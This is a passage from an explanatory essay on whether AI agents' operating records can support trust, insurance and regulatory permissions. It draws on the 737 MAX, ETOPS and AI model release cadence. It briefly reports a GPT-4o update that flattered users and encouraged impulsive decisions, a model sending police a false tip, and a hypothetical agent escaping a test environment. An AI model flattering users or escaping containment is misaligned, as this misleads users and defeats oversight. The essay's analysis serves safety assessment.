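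Legal uncertainty can make even a reliable product hard to insure. A model could answer every question correctly and still expose its developer to a copyright claim over its training data. One court ruling can also increase the liability of thousands of companies at once. CSIS cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this compares running totals, which can only go up, and use of the technology grew enormously in those years.

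Competition can push insurance prices up or down. Insurers competing for new customers may charge too little and vet customers too lightly, as happened in cyber insurance before the ransomware surge. An insurer may also exclude AI from a general policy so that it can sell AI cover separately.

The absence of claims is equally hard to interpret. The shop won't claim for a $40 overpayment if its policy makes it cover the first $1,000 of any loss, and customers the agent wrongly refuses may never sue. Serious cases often settle in private. Claims therefore best record failures that are expensive, visible and somebody's legal responsibility.

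### CSIS's four proposals

CSIS proposes starting with an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots do, and the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS expects actuaries to estimate basic failure rates from these reports, but they would also need data on exposure, meaning how much customers use AI. Insurers could ask customers for this data or, with the customer's consent, get it from the model's supplier.

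The second proposal is to form a working group of state and federal officials to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and identify the gaps in coverage they leave. Insurers would also have to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's of London required for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would probably respond by adding exclusions, but customers would at least learn about them before suffering a loss, and insurers could start counting AI claims separately.

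Third, the federal government would prepare to cover catastrophic losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. Insurers would pay first, then a fund from the AI industry, then the government. In one version CSIS cites, the private layer would be about $500 million and the industry fund would hold tens of billions. CSIS says this would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened, but the promise of a rescue may itself lead companies to take more risks. Partly for this reason, CSIS wants the industry to pay before the government. It would also wait for loss data before setting the terms.

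The last proposal is for governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets it license up to five of these organisations in a pilot from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as evidence in court. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the CSIS paper.

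The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier could still lose business by being strict. Letting the regulator or the insurer choose the verifier would deal with the objection more directly.

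The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem is serious enough to need such measures. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risks. The new products lend their argument some support, although coverage limits are still low.

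### Insurers as regulators

CSIS favours giving insurers a larger role because they can change their conditions faster than a legislature can pass a law. It accepts that this gives unelected companies some control over public safety, though they don't have to consider harms beyond their own losses. An insurer has little financial reason to prevent a harm that its customers will never have to pay for. For example, if a hiring program rejects good candidates who never find out why, no claim follows and the premium stays the same.

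Cyber insurance also shows that insurers don't always check carefully, even with their own money at stake. An insurer that demands expensive safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the difference may not show up in claims for years. Abraham and Sharkey's comparison with cyber insurance is therefore only partly reassuring, since that market grew even though insurers learned little about which customers were secure.

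Insurers may also keep what they learn to themselves, because claims data help them set better prices than their rivals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. It recommends that insurers pool their data, but concludes that governments will probably have to require some disclosure.

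## Does one version's record count for the next?

Suppose the online shop has 10,000 checked refunds on record when its supplier announces a better model. The refund agent will keep its name, and customers may not notice any difference. The shop has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

A change to the model, instructions, tools or safeguards creates a new version. With new users or tasks, the version stays the same but operates under different conditions from those in which its record was built.

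| What changes | Example at the shop | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model replaces the old one | Supplier |
| Instructions | The agent is to be more generous to regular customers | Shop |
| Tools | A field in the payment software gets a new name | Payment company |
| Safeguards | A filter for suspicious requests becomes less strict | Supplier |
| Users | Customers in another country start buying | Shop |
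| Tasks | The agent begins to handle exchanges as well | Shop |

The shop controls only half of these changes and may not hear about the others. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise operators to document every change, even to a prompt, and to retest whatever it affects. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary software touches, but this is much harder with a language model because one new sentence of instructions could influence any answer.

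### Proven in use

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a chemical plant wants to use a familiar pressure sensor in an emergency shutdown system, but nobody has assessed the sensor under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The plant may argue that the sensor is "proven in use", meaning that its operating history can replace the missing assessment.

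The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence for arguing that a sensor is proven in use. The plant using it needs records of the sensor's hours in use and of every revision to its built-in software. The plant must also separate dangerous failures from safe ones, have evidence of the manufacturer's quality control, and show that the old application is "clearly comparable" to the new one. Few businesses that use AI agents could supply all this.

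Salako, Strigini and Zhao write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021) that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They see some merit in the objection that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less it should count.

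In aviation, the same kind of evidence is called service history. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) provides decision diagrams for judging whether a record from one setting applies in another. An assessor compares the product's configuration, connections to other equipment, operating modes and surroundings in the two settings. Most paths through the diagrams end with the assessor discarding the record.

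One European standard for air navigation software doesn't accept service history at the most critical level. At the next level, it requires at least a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure. By the rule of three, a failure-free year shows only that failures come less often than about once in 2,900 hours, so the strict limits are understandable.

If a track record counted only for an identical AI system, the shop would have to start its record over after every update, but ignoring updates would be worse.

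### When the replacement is probably better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) looked for a position between these extremes in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They considered an assessor who knows something about the old system's failure rate and has some confidence that the new system is no worse. Regulators often reason this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

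Suppose the shop's owner is certain that the new agent is no worse than the old one. The owner starts with the same beliefs about the new agent's error rate as about the old one's, then updates them with trial results. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this can make the new agent look more reliable than the evidence justifies, even though the approach may seem cautious.

For example, an owner might think the old agent is equally likely to get one refund in 10,000 wrong or one in 100. The new agent then handles 500 refunds without a mistake. An agent that gets one in 100 wrong would have less than a 1% chance of doing that, so an owner who applies the same starting beliefs to the new agent can almost rule out the higher error rate.

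But the new agent may be an improvement only if the old one was bad. If the old agent's error rate was one in 10,000, the new agent's could be the same. If the old agent's rate was one in 100, the new agent's could be one in 500. An agent with that rate has a 37% chance of getting through 500 refunds without a mistake, so the trial does much less to rule it out.

| Expected wrong refunds per 10,000 | Reusing beliefs about the old agent | Improved only where the old agent was bad |
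|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 50.5 | 10.5 |
| After 500 correct refunds | 1.7 | 6.3 |

The agent in the second column is never worse than the old one, and before the trial its expected error rate is much lower. After a clean trial, its expected error rate is almost four times the rate in the first column. This can happen because a terrible agent is likely to fail the trial, while improvement can turn it into a mediocre agent, which will often pass.

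In one of the paper's examples, the old system is expected to fail about once in 1,000 uses. The assessor is certain that the new one is no worse and sees it complete 100,000 uses without a failure. The highest expected failure rate consistent with this evidence is about 26 in a million, compared with about 9 in a million if the assessor reused the old beliefs.

Assessors are rarely certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, and even a little doubt makes a large difference. If they are only 90% confident, the cautious estimate in this example never falls below about 86 in a million, however long the new system runs without failing. Like other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the method treats doubt in the least favorable way, which here means assuming that the new system is worse in exactly the cases where the old one was best.

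The old system's record can still reduce testing when confidence in the improvement is very high. Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with a standard calculation that ignores the old system and uses a 99% confidence level. To support a claim of 26 failures per million uses, their method requires 100,000 failure-free uses, while the standard calculation requires 175,000. With 90% confidence in the improvement, their method requires more testing than the standard one, with 100,000 failure-free uses needed for a claim that the standard calculation would support after about 40,000. The comparison is rough because one method limits the expected failure rate and the other gives an upper bound on the true rate.

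### Reasons to expect an improvement

The shop needs good grounds for its confidence in the improvement, because so much depends on it. Salako and colleagues describe several common grounds, some stronger than others.

Adding an independent safety check gives the strongest grounds for counting the old version's record toward the new one. If the shop keeps its agent and adds a fixed rule that blocks any payment larger than the purchase, the new version should make no overpayment that the old one wouldn't have made. Fixing a known defect gives weaker grounds because some repairs introduce new faults, a risk the shop could estimate from how often earlier repairs made things worse. Using a better development method gives weaker grounds still, because a method that usually produces better systems can produce a bad one.

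A new language model mostly falls into the last group. Even retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour in other ways, so the update is more like a replacement than a repair.

A longer record for the old system can reduce the confidence an assessor can justify in the new one. Salako and colleagues used figures for driverless cars to work through a case in which the assessor is 95% confident that the new situation is no worse than the old. Confidence in the new situation peaks after roughly 500 million failure-free miles in the old one, and then falls. By then the car appears to have been almost perfect in the old situation, so "no worse" is a very demanding standard. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the 5% doubt applies precisely when the old situation was this safe.

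The decline shows that those beliefs are incomplete. An assessor may have reason to expect an improvement however good the old system was, for example because the new one adds a safety check. If the assessor includes that expectation in the beliefs, more clean use of the old system no longer changes confidence in the improvement.

### Winter evidence for summer driving

The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, the August 2026 paper on driverless cars, gives the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions, such as rain and darkness, make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. On that basis, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, though the assessor uses judgment to get from those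 percentages to 90%.

The 1,000 clean winter scenarios raised confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Only about 120 more clean summer scenarios would have done the same, so one summer scenario adds about as much confidence as eight winter ones. Winter scenarios beyond the first 1,000 add almost nothing.

The old evidence is easier to apply in this example because the car runs the same software throughout. The researchers leave software updates for future work. An AI agent that gets a new model and new customers in the same month would need an argument that its old record still counts after both changes.

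### The Boeing 737 MAX

Littlewood and colleagues warn that a new component that meets its specification can still make the whole system less reliable if the specification is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX is a tragic example. Earlier 737s had flown for half a century, and the generation before the MAX had an excellent safety record. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as an amendment to the existing design, which let Boeing rely on earlier approvals for much of the aircraft.

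The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but not about MCAS, which none of them had carried. The similarity between the aircraft still influenced what pilots learned. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

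MCAS itself also changed during development. Boeing first planned to let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers told government investigators that they hadn't known about the change.

Combining the MAX's record with that of earlier 737s would have made the problem hard to see even after its two crashes, because two more accidents hardly change an average over half a century of flights. The MAX's own short record was far more alarming. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

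### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. The model had been in use for almost a year, and the company had already made several major updates under the same name. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

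In its account of the failure, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that had limited flattery.

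Millions of satisfactory conversations with earlier versions couldn't have revealed this fault, because the update introduced it. The trial couldn't reveal it either if users' approval counted as success, since people often approve of flattery. The old record was still useful, because OpenAI had a version whose behaviour it knew and could go back to.

### Are newer models more reliable?

A more capable model may not be more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They found only small gains in reliability across 24 months of releases, although accuracy had improved much more.

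They measured reliability separately from accuracy, with 12 scores in four groups:

- consistency: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it copes with rephrased requests, altered data formats and faulty tools;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

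To score the consistency of results, the researchers run each task several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given case, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one refund agent always handles the same 80% of cases correctly and always fails on the other 20%. A second agent has an 80% chance of success on every case. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. The shop could learn which cases the first agent gets wrong and send them to staff, but it couldn't do that with the second, which might fail on any case.

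The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and a different weighting could change the size of the gains. The researchers leave safety out of the average because good scores on the other measures could hide a rare catastrophe. The tests measure how models behave on two benchmarks, not how often they fail in a particular business.

The study shows that a higher accuracy score is weak evidence that an update is at least as reliable as the version it replaces, so the shop would have to test reliability separately, on its own refunds. The study predates the models of autumn 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the same is true of them.

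### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also decide in advance what a maker will have to prove when it updates a system. Mutuel and colleagues describe an early form of this in American rail safety plans, which may list predefined changes to train control systems. The railway can make these changes without treating them as new designs, as long as the system still meets the minimum performance standard.

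The FDA offers makers of medical devices a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each must achieve;
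3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a program looks for tumours in X-rays. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided the retrained program still finds a stated share of the tumours in a separate set of images. If it falls short, the manufacturer keeps the old version. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would normally require a new application.

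The law also limits gradual drift. Another manufacturer may claim that its device is equivalent to the version the FDA originally cleared, but not to a version later changed under a plan. Without this rule, a series of small changes could result in a device very different from any the agency had examined.

These plans work best when a product has a narrow purpose and its maker can describe the next change. A general-purpose model meets neither condition, because its purpose is whatever users ask of it and replacing it may change its behaviour on every task at once. A plan could require thousands of tests and still miss a new kind of failure. The GPT-4o update, for example, might well have passed unless somebody had thought to include a test for flattery.

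A plan would suit the refund agent much better. Before switching models, the shop could run its 10,000 old cases through the new version without issuing any refunds. Staff have already checked the old decisions, so they would only need to examine the cases where the two versions disagree. If there were 40 of these and the new version was right in 35, the shop would have direct evidence that it did better on past cases. The shop would still need a supervised trial with live customers, who may respond differently to the new agent, and a rule for returning to the old version.

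The developer of a general-purpose model could support such plans without having one for the whole model. It could announce changes in advance, publish each version's results on a fixed set of tests, and keep the previous version available while customers run their own tests. Developers already sell access to some dated versions that they promise not to alter. A customer can build a record on one of these versions, but only until the developer retires it.

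## Can records form before systems are replaced?

A useful record of the refund agent has to accumulate before the developer withdraws its model or the shop switches to a newer one, and either can happen quickly.

### How long versions last

From August 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship model every 67 days on average. Anthropic's Opus models and Google's cheaper Flash models followed one another about as fast:

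| Models | Releases counted | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagships | 8, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 67 |
| Anthropic Opus | 7, from August 2025 to September 2026 | 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 69 |
| Google Flash | 5, from December 2025 to September 2026 | 153, 63, 23, 20 | 65 |
| Google's top models | 3, from November 2025 to October 2026 | 93, 236 | 165 |

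The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays available, and the Google dates come from Google's list of changes. Most of the Opus dates are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which sets the earliest retirement date for a current model a year after its release. The averages depend on which releases count as major. The OpenAI row leaves out cheaper models and versions specialised for chat or coding.

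A model can remain available after its developer releases a newer one. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, but other companies' software can use GPT-5 until December 11, 2026, sixteen months after GPT-5's release. A developer may remove a model from one of its own products before it ends other companies' access. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from its coding product Codex on August 31 for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. It still sells access to the model for use in other software.

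Some versions disappear much sooner. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025, in January made it the default for customers who asked for the latest Pro model, and shut it down in March. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and 56 days later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the shop had built its refund agent on 3.7 Flash, the agent would have become a new version that day, even if the shop had never changed the software.

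OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for a preview. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and says it has deprecated most models about a year after release. An institution that always uses the newest model therefore has about two months to build a record, while one that stays with one dated version may have a year or more.

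### Longer tasks for each new model

The work that people give to AI agents also changes. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had exceeded the earlier trend.

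METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's data implied that time horizons had been doubling about every 129 days (95% range: 104 to 158). At that rate, the horizon grows by about 60% in 90 days, so a record from last quarter may cover shorter tasks than people now give agents.

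METR is struggling to keep up with new models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, time horizons above 16 hours can't be measured reliably with the current tasks, and several recent models have no published time horizon. METR reports the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, because measuring the 99% level accurately would take many more tasks. A shop would want its refund agent to be right far more often than 80% of the time, so it can't rely on these figures in place of its own record.

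### What 90 days of use can show

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day for 90 days without a failure. That is 900,000 tasks, so by the rule of three the record supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than

3 ÷ 900,000 = 1 in 300,000.

At a million tasks a day, the bound is 3 ÷ 90,000,000, or 1 in 30 million. The same arithmetic gives the time a clean record would need to support a chosen limit:

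| Failure rate to rule out | At 10,000 tasks a day | At a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 years | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 822 years | 8 years |

Two months of use is long enough to build a record of a system's common failures, because a widely used model can handle more cases in a week than most human professionals do in a career.

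These figures assume that tasks are independent, that staff detect every failure, and that the version and its conditions of use stay the same. If failures cluster as strongly as in the earlier example of customers' files, the bound of 1 in 300,000 weakens to about 1 in 6,000. If tasks are independent but staff notice only one failure in ten, the bound weakens to 1 in 30,000. A million tasks a day will also include many kinds of work, so if 1% are refunds, the refund record grows by only 10,000 tasks a day.

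### Failures that come to light late

An institution can count a task as a success only after people have had time to notice and report any failure. If that takes 60 days, then on day 90 only the tasks from the first 30 days count, so the clean record covers 300,000 tasks instead of 900,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the delay is 90 days or more, the version will be replaced before any of its record is complete.

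If a model is in use for 90 days, and a failure takes 30 days to detect, 15 to report and 45 to investigate, the findings about a failure on the first day arrive on the last. These figures are plausible, since Anthropic took about two months just to discover that a model had sent the police a false tip. Insurance claims can take years, by which time the developer has probably retired the model. Findings that arrive this late can still help engineers improve the model's successors, but they can't help anyone decide whether to keep using the model itself.

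How much a record can show in 90 days therefore depends on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Example | Evidence after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and immediate | The agent pays the wrong refund | Good, even at 10,000 tasks a day |
| Rare and immediate | One task in 10 million deletes a company's database | About nine cases at a million tasks a day, but only a 9% chance of seeing any at 10,000 |
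| Slow | Bad medical advice delays a diagnosis by a year | Almost none |
| Possible only with a new capability | An agent becomes able to break out of a secure test environment | Possibly some for the new version, but none from earlier ones |

More time would help reveal rare and slow harms, but it would not make an old model's record informative about a new capability. If a model can't break out of a test environment, its record of staying inside doesn't show whether a model that could break out would do so.

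### How two-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when airlines wanted to fly two-engine jets across oceans. US rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport so that if one engine failed, the crew could land before the other failed too. This caution dated from the era of piston engines, which in 1952 failed about once every 4,000 flight hours (DeSantis, 2013, *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*). Jet engines were far more reliable, but nobody wanted to rely on crashes at sea to measure how reliable they were.

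The FAA instead let airlines fly farther in steps, under a programme known as ETOPS. On February 1, 1985, a TWA Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that took it 75 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, with eleven FAA representatives watching the engine readings. Longer limits followed, which the FAA (2007) describes in its later rule on extended operations:

| Year | Limit | Engine shutdowns allowed | Airline's experience |
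|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months of 120-minute flights |

An aircraft and its engines normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. A shutdown rate at the stricter limit would produce about five shutdowns in that time. Five events give only a rough estimate of a rate, so engineers also studied the cause of each shutdown and listed the repairs that would prevent another. After approval, the FAA kept monitoring shutdowns across the worldwide fleet and could withdraw it.

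The method worked because a single shutdown is a near miss that happens often enough to count. Suppose an aircraft flies for eight hours and each engine fails 0.02 times per 1,000 hours. The chance that one of the two engines fails during the flight is about

2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032.

If the other engine then has to run alone for three hours, the chance that it also fails is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. Multiplying this by the chance that the first engine fails gives about one double failure in 52 million flights. Showing this directly would take about 156 million flights without a double failure.

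The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. ETOPS therefore also restricts maintenance on both engines at once, since one mechanic could make the same mistake on both. A 1987 study that the FAA commissioned from MIT criticised the agency for not stating clearly how it assessed risk, and for letting airlines carry passengers on these routes without first practising a diversion on one engine.

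### The Boeing 777

Under the rules, a new aircraft could need up to two years in service before an airline could use the full 180 minutes. Boeing was about to sell the 777, a large long-range jet with two engines, to airlines that wanted to fly it across oceans from the start. It proposed that the FAA accept testing and design work instead of service experience.

Aircraft makers had previously expected engines to become reliable through repairs after release. For the 777, Boeing set a maximum engine shutdown rate in advance and divided it among the components, giving each a maximum failure rate. The FAA required Boeing to show that the 777 had none of the known design flaws of earlier aircraft, to run demanding tests on the ground and in the air, and to check the maintenance procedures. A system for reporting and fixing problems had to operate before certification and continue through early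 service. In 1995, as the 777 entered service, the FAA approved it for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

Regulators had reason to be careful. DeSantis recounts that engine makers had proposed the same kind of early approval twice before, and both proposals failed because the engines performed worse than expected. One engine had a very low shutdown rate at first, but that was insufficient evidence of its reliability.

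Later experience supported the 777's approval. In March 2003, the crew of a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other, and landed safely in Hawaii. By 2004, airlines worldwide were making over 1,000 ETOPS flights a day with two-engine aircraft, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985. Engine shutdown rates had fallen to less than half their 1980s level.

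Boeing also designed the 787 from the start for long flights over water. In January 2013, after two serious battery failures, regulators grounded every 787 worldwide. The aircraft used lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners of this kind, so engineers had few past failures to design against. DeSantis argues that new aviation technology needs the same discipline as ETOPS. The case suggests that testing can replace experience only where engineers already know how things fail.

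### Does AI have an equivalent?

By 1990, engineers had decades of records on how jet engines fail. They could trace a shutdown to a bearing or an oil leak, redesign the part, and run it on a test stand under flight loads. A shutdown was easy to recognise, and engineers could calculate the chance of a disaster from the shutdown rate.

AI developers have part of this knowledge. They can keep a list of past failures and test each new model for them, as OpenAI could now do for flattery. But nobody can divide a language model into parts and set an acceptable failure rate for each. Test questions also resemble real use less closely than a test stand resembles flight, because customers keep making new kinds of requests. A second copy of the same model protects against failure less well than a second engine does, since both copies may make the same mistake.

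The equivalent is much closer for the ordinary software around a model. Suppose the refund agent proposes a serious overpayment once in 1,000 refunds, and a fixed rule outside the model misses one such overpayment in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a serious overpayment gets through once in 10 million refunds. At 10,000 refunds a day, the shop could not confirm that rate directly in 90 days, but it could measure the agent's error rate in a few days and test the rule on 30,000 simulated overpayments in an afternoon. The calculation would be wrong if the agent and the rule fail on the same refunds, for example because both read the same wrong purchase price.

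### More evidence from each version

Keeping versions available for longer is the simplest remedy. A full year at 10,000 tasks a day would tighten the bound from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 1.2 million. The extra time would help even more where failures are discovered late. With a 60-day delay, only a third of a 90-day record is complete when the version is retired, compared with five-sixths of a one-year record.

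Long-lived versions have drawbacks. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, though the company accepts that retirement also limits research. Old versions can also be worse. Suppose an old model fails twice in 100,000 tasks and a new one fails half as often. A business with a million tasks a day would have about 900 extra failures if it waited 90 days to switch. A regulator should therefore want old versions to stay available without forcing everyone to use them.

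Faster reporting, like keeping a system in use longer, would lengthen the complete part of its record. For a 90-day record, cutting the reporting delay from 60 days to 15 would raise the complete part from 30 days to 75. Better monitoring and shorter legal deadlines could achieve this for a deleted database, but deadlines would not make an illness appear sooner.

Sharing records would let organizations collect more cases in the same amount of time. If 100 shops that each handle 10,000 refunds a day used the same model with similar instructions, their combined record would grow by a million refunds a day. Sharing between developers is less useful for calculating failure rates, because their models differ, but it would give each developer a longer list of known failures to test for. The FAA could ask Boeing to rule out past design flaws only because investigators had already documented them.

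A record for a stable component can outlast several models. The shop's payment rule, its logs and its procedure for sending difficult cases to staff may stay the same while the agent's model changes six times. Their record still needs checking after each change, because a new model may make kinds of requests that the payment rule has never been applied to.

### Slower release

Developers could also release new models less often. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI. The signatories, who numbered 1,324 in one count (quoted in Willison, 2026), include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that once AI can automate AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand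 or control them.

The statement's signatories ask for tools for slowing down, not an immediate slowdown. They say competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

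In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they call for cooperation until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. Amodei went further in an essay on November 30. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, which include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

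Critics disagree about what a slowdown could achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's plan too weak because making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. China has dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports pacing on the grounds that a smoother path will lead to advanced AI faster, which is the opposite of most advocates' reason.

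The effect of a slowdown on track records depends on whether companies slow releases or development. Doubling the time between releases would at most double each version's exposure, a small gain for harms that need a hundred times more. If companies released models less often but kept developing them at the same speed, each release would also be a bigger jump from the last, and the old record would be less useful for predicting its behavior. Slowing development itself would avoid this problem and give investigators time to finish their work. But *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't specify how much trouble-free use, or what failure rate, would justify the next step.

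ETOPS offers a way to set such a condition without fixing a release date. The FAA let airlines fly the 767 on ordinary routes before its engines had run for 250,000 hours, then allowed longer routes on the basis of its record. A regulator could similarly let developers release a model when they liked, but keep its agents away from payments, medical decisions or critical computer systems until that version had completed a set amount of use with few enough failures. A developer that replaced its model every two months would keep losing those permissions unless it could show, as Boeing did, that it knew how earlier versions had failed and had removed the causes.

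## How can a record mislead?

If regulators gave AI agents wider permissions only after enough use with few enough failures, developers would have a strong reason to make their records look good. Some would build better agents. But recorded failures can also fall while the system gets worse, often without anyone lying.

### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose a chain of shops uses refund agents that make 20 serious mistakes per 100,000 refunds, and staff report half of them. A year later the agents make 30, but staff have stopped checking so closely and report only a fifth:

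| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True failures per 100,000 refunds | 20 | 30 |
| Share that staff report | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded failures per 100,000 refunds | 10 | 6 |

The true failure rate has risen by half, while the recorded rate has fallen by 40%.

A milder version of this seems to have happened in American intensive care units, where patients on ventilators often catch pneumonia. Hospitals report cases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose figures showed a fall of up to 71% between 2006 and 2012, according to RT Magazine's *VAP Rates Not Decreasing After All*. Mark Metersky of the University of Connecticut and colleagues checked patients' charts instead and found pneumonia in 10.8% of patients in 2005–2006 and 9.7% in 2012–2013 (Relias Media, *Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia Rates Might Not Have Dropped, After All*, 2016). Metersky thought biased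 reporting by hospitals was the most likely explanation for the difference. The illness has no standard definition, which leaves room for judgment in doubtful cases. Robbins (2016), in *VAP Rates Unchanged*, adds that federal payment incentives for low rates may have influenced those judgments.

Auditors can expose this kind of error by looking for failures themselves in a random sample of cases and checking how many were recorded. The rarer the failures, the larger the sample must be. About one ventilator patient in ten had pneumonia, so 1,856 charts were enough. If auditors checked 1,000 refunds from the second year, they would have about a three in four chance of finding no serious mistakes. Checking 100,000 would turn up about 30 serious mistakes, of which staff would have reported six. The estimated reporting share would then be 20%, with a 95% range of 8% to 39%, which is enough to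 show that it had fallen below 50%. Auditors could reduce the work by checking a larger share of the large or disputed refunds, where serious mistakes are more likely.

### What Cruise left out

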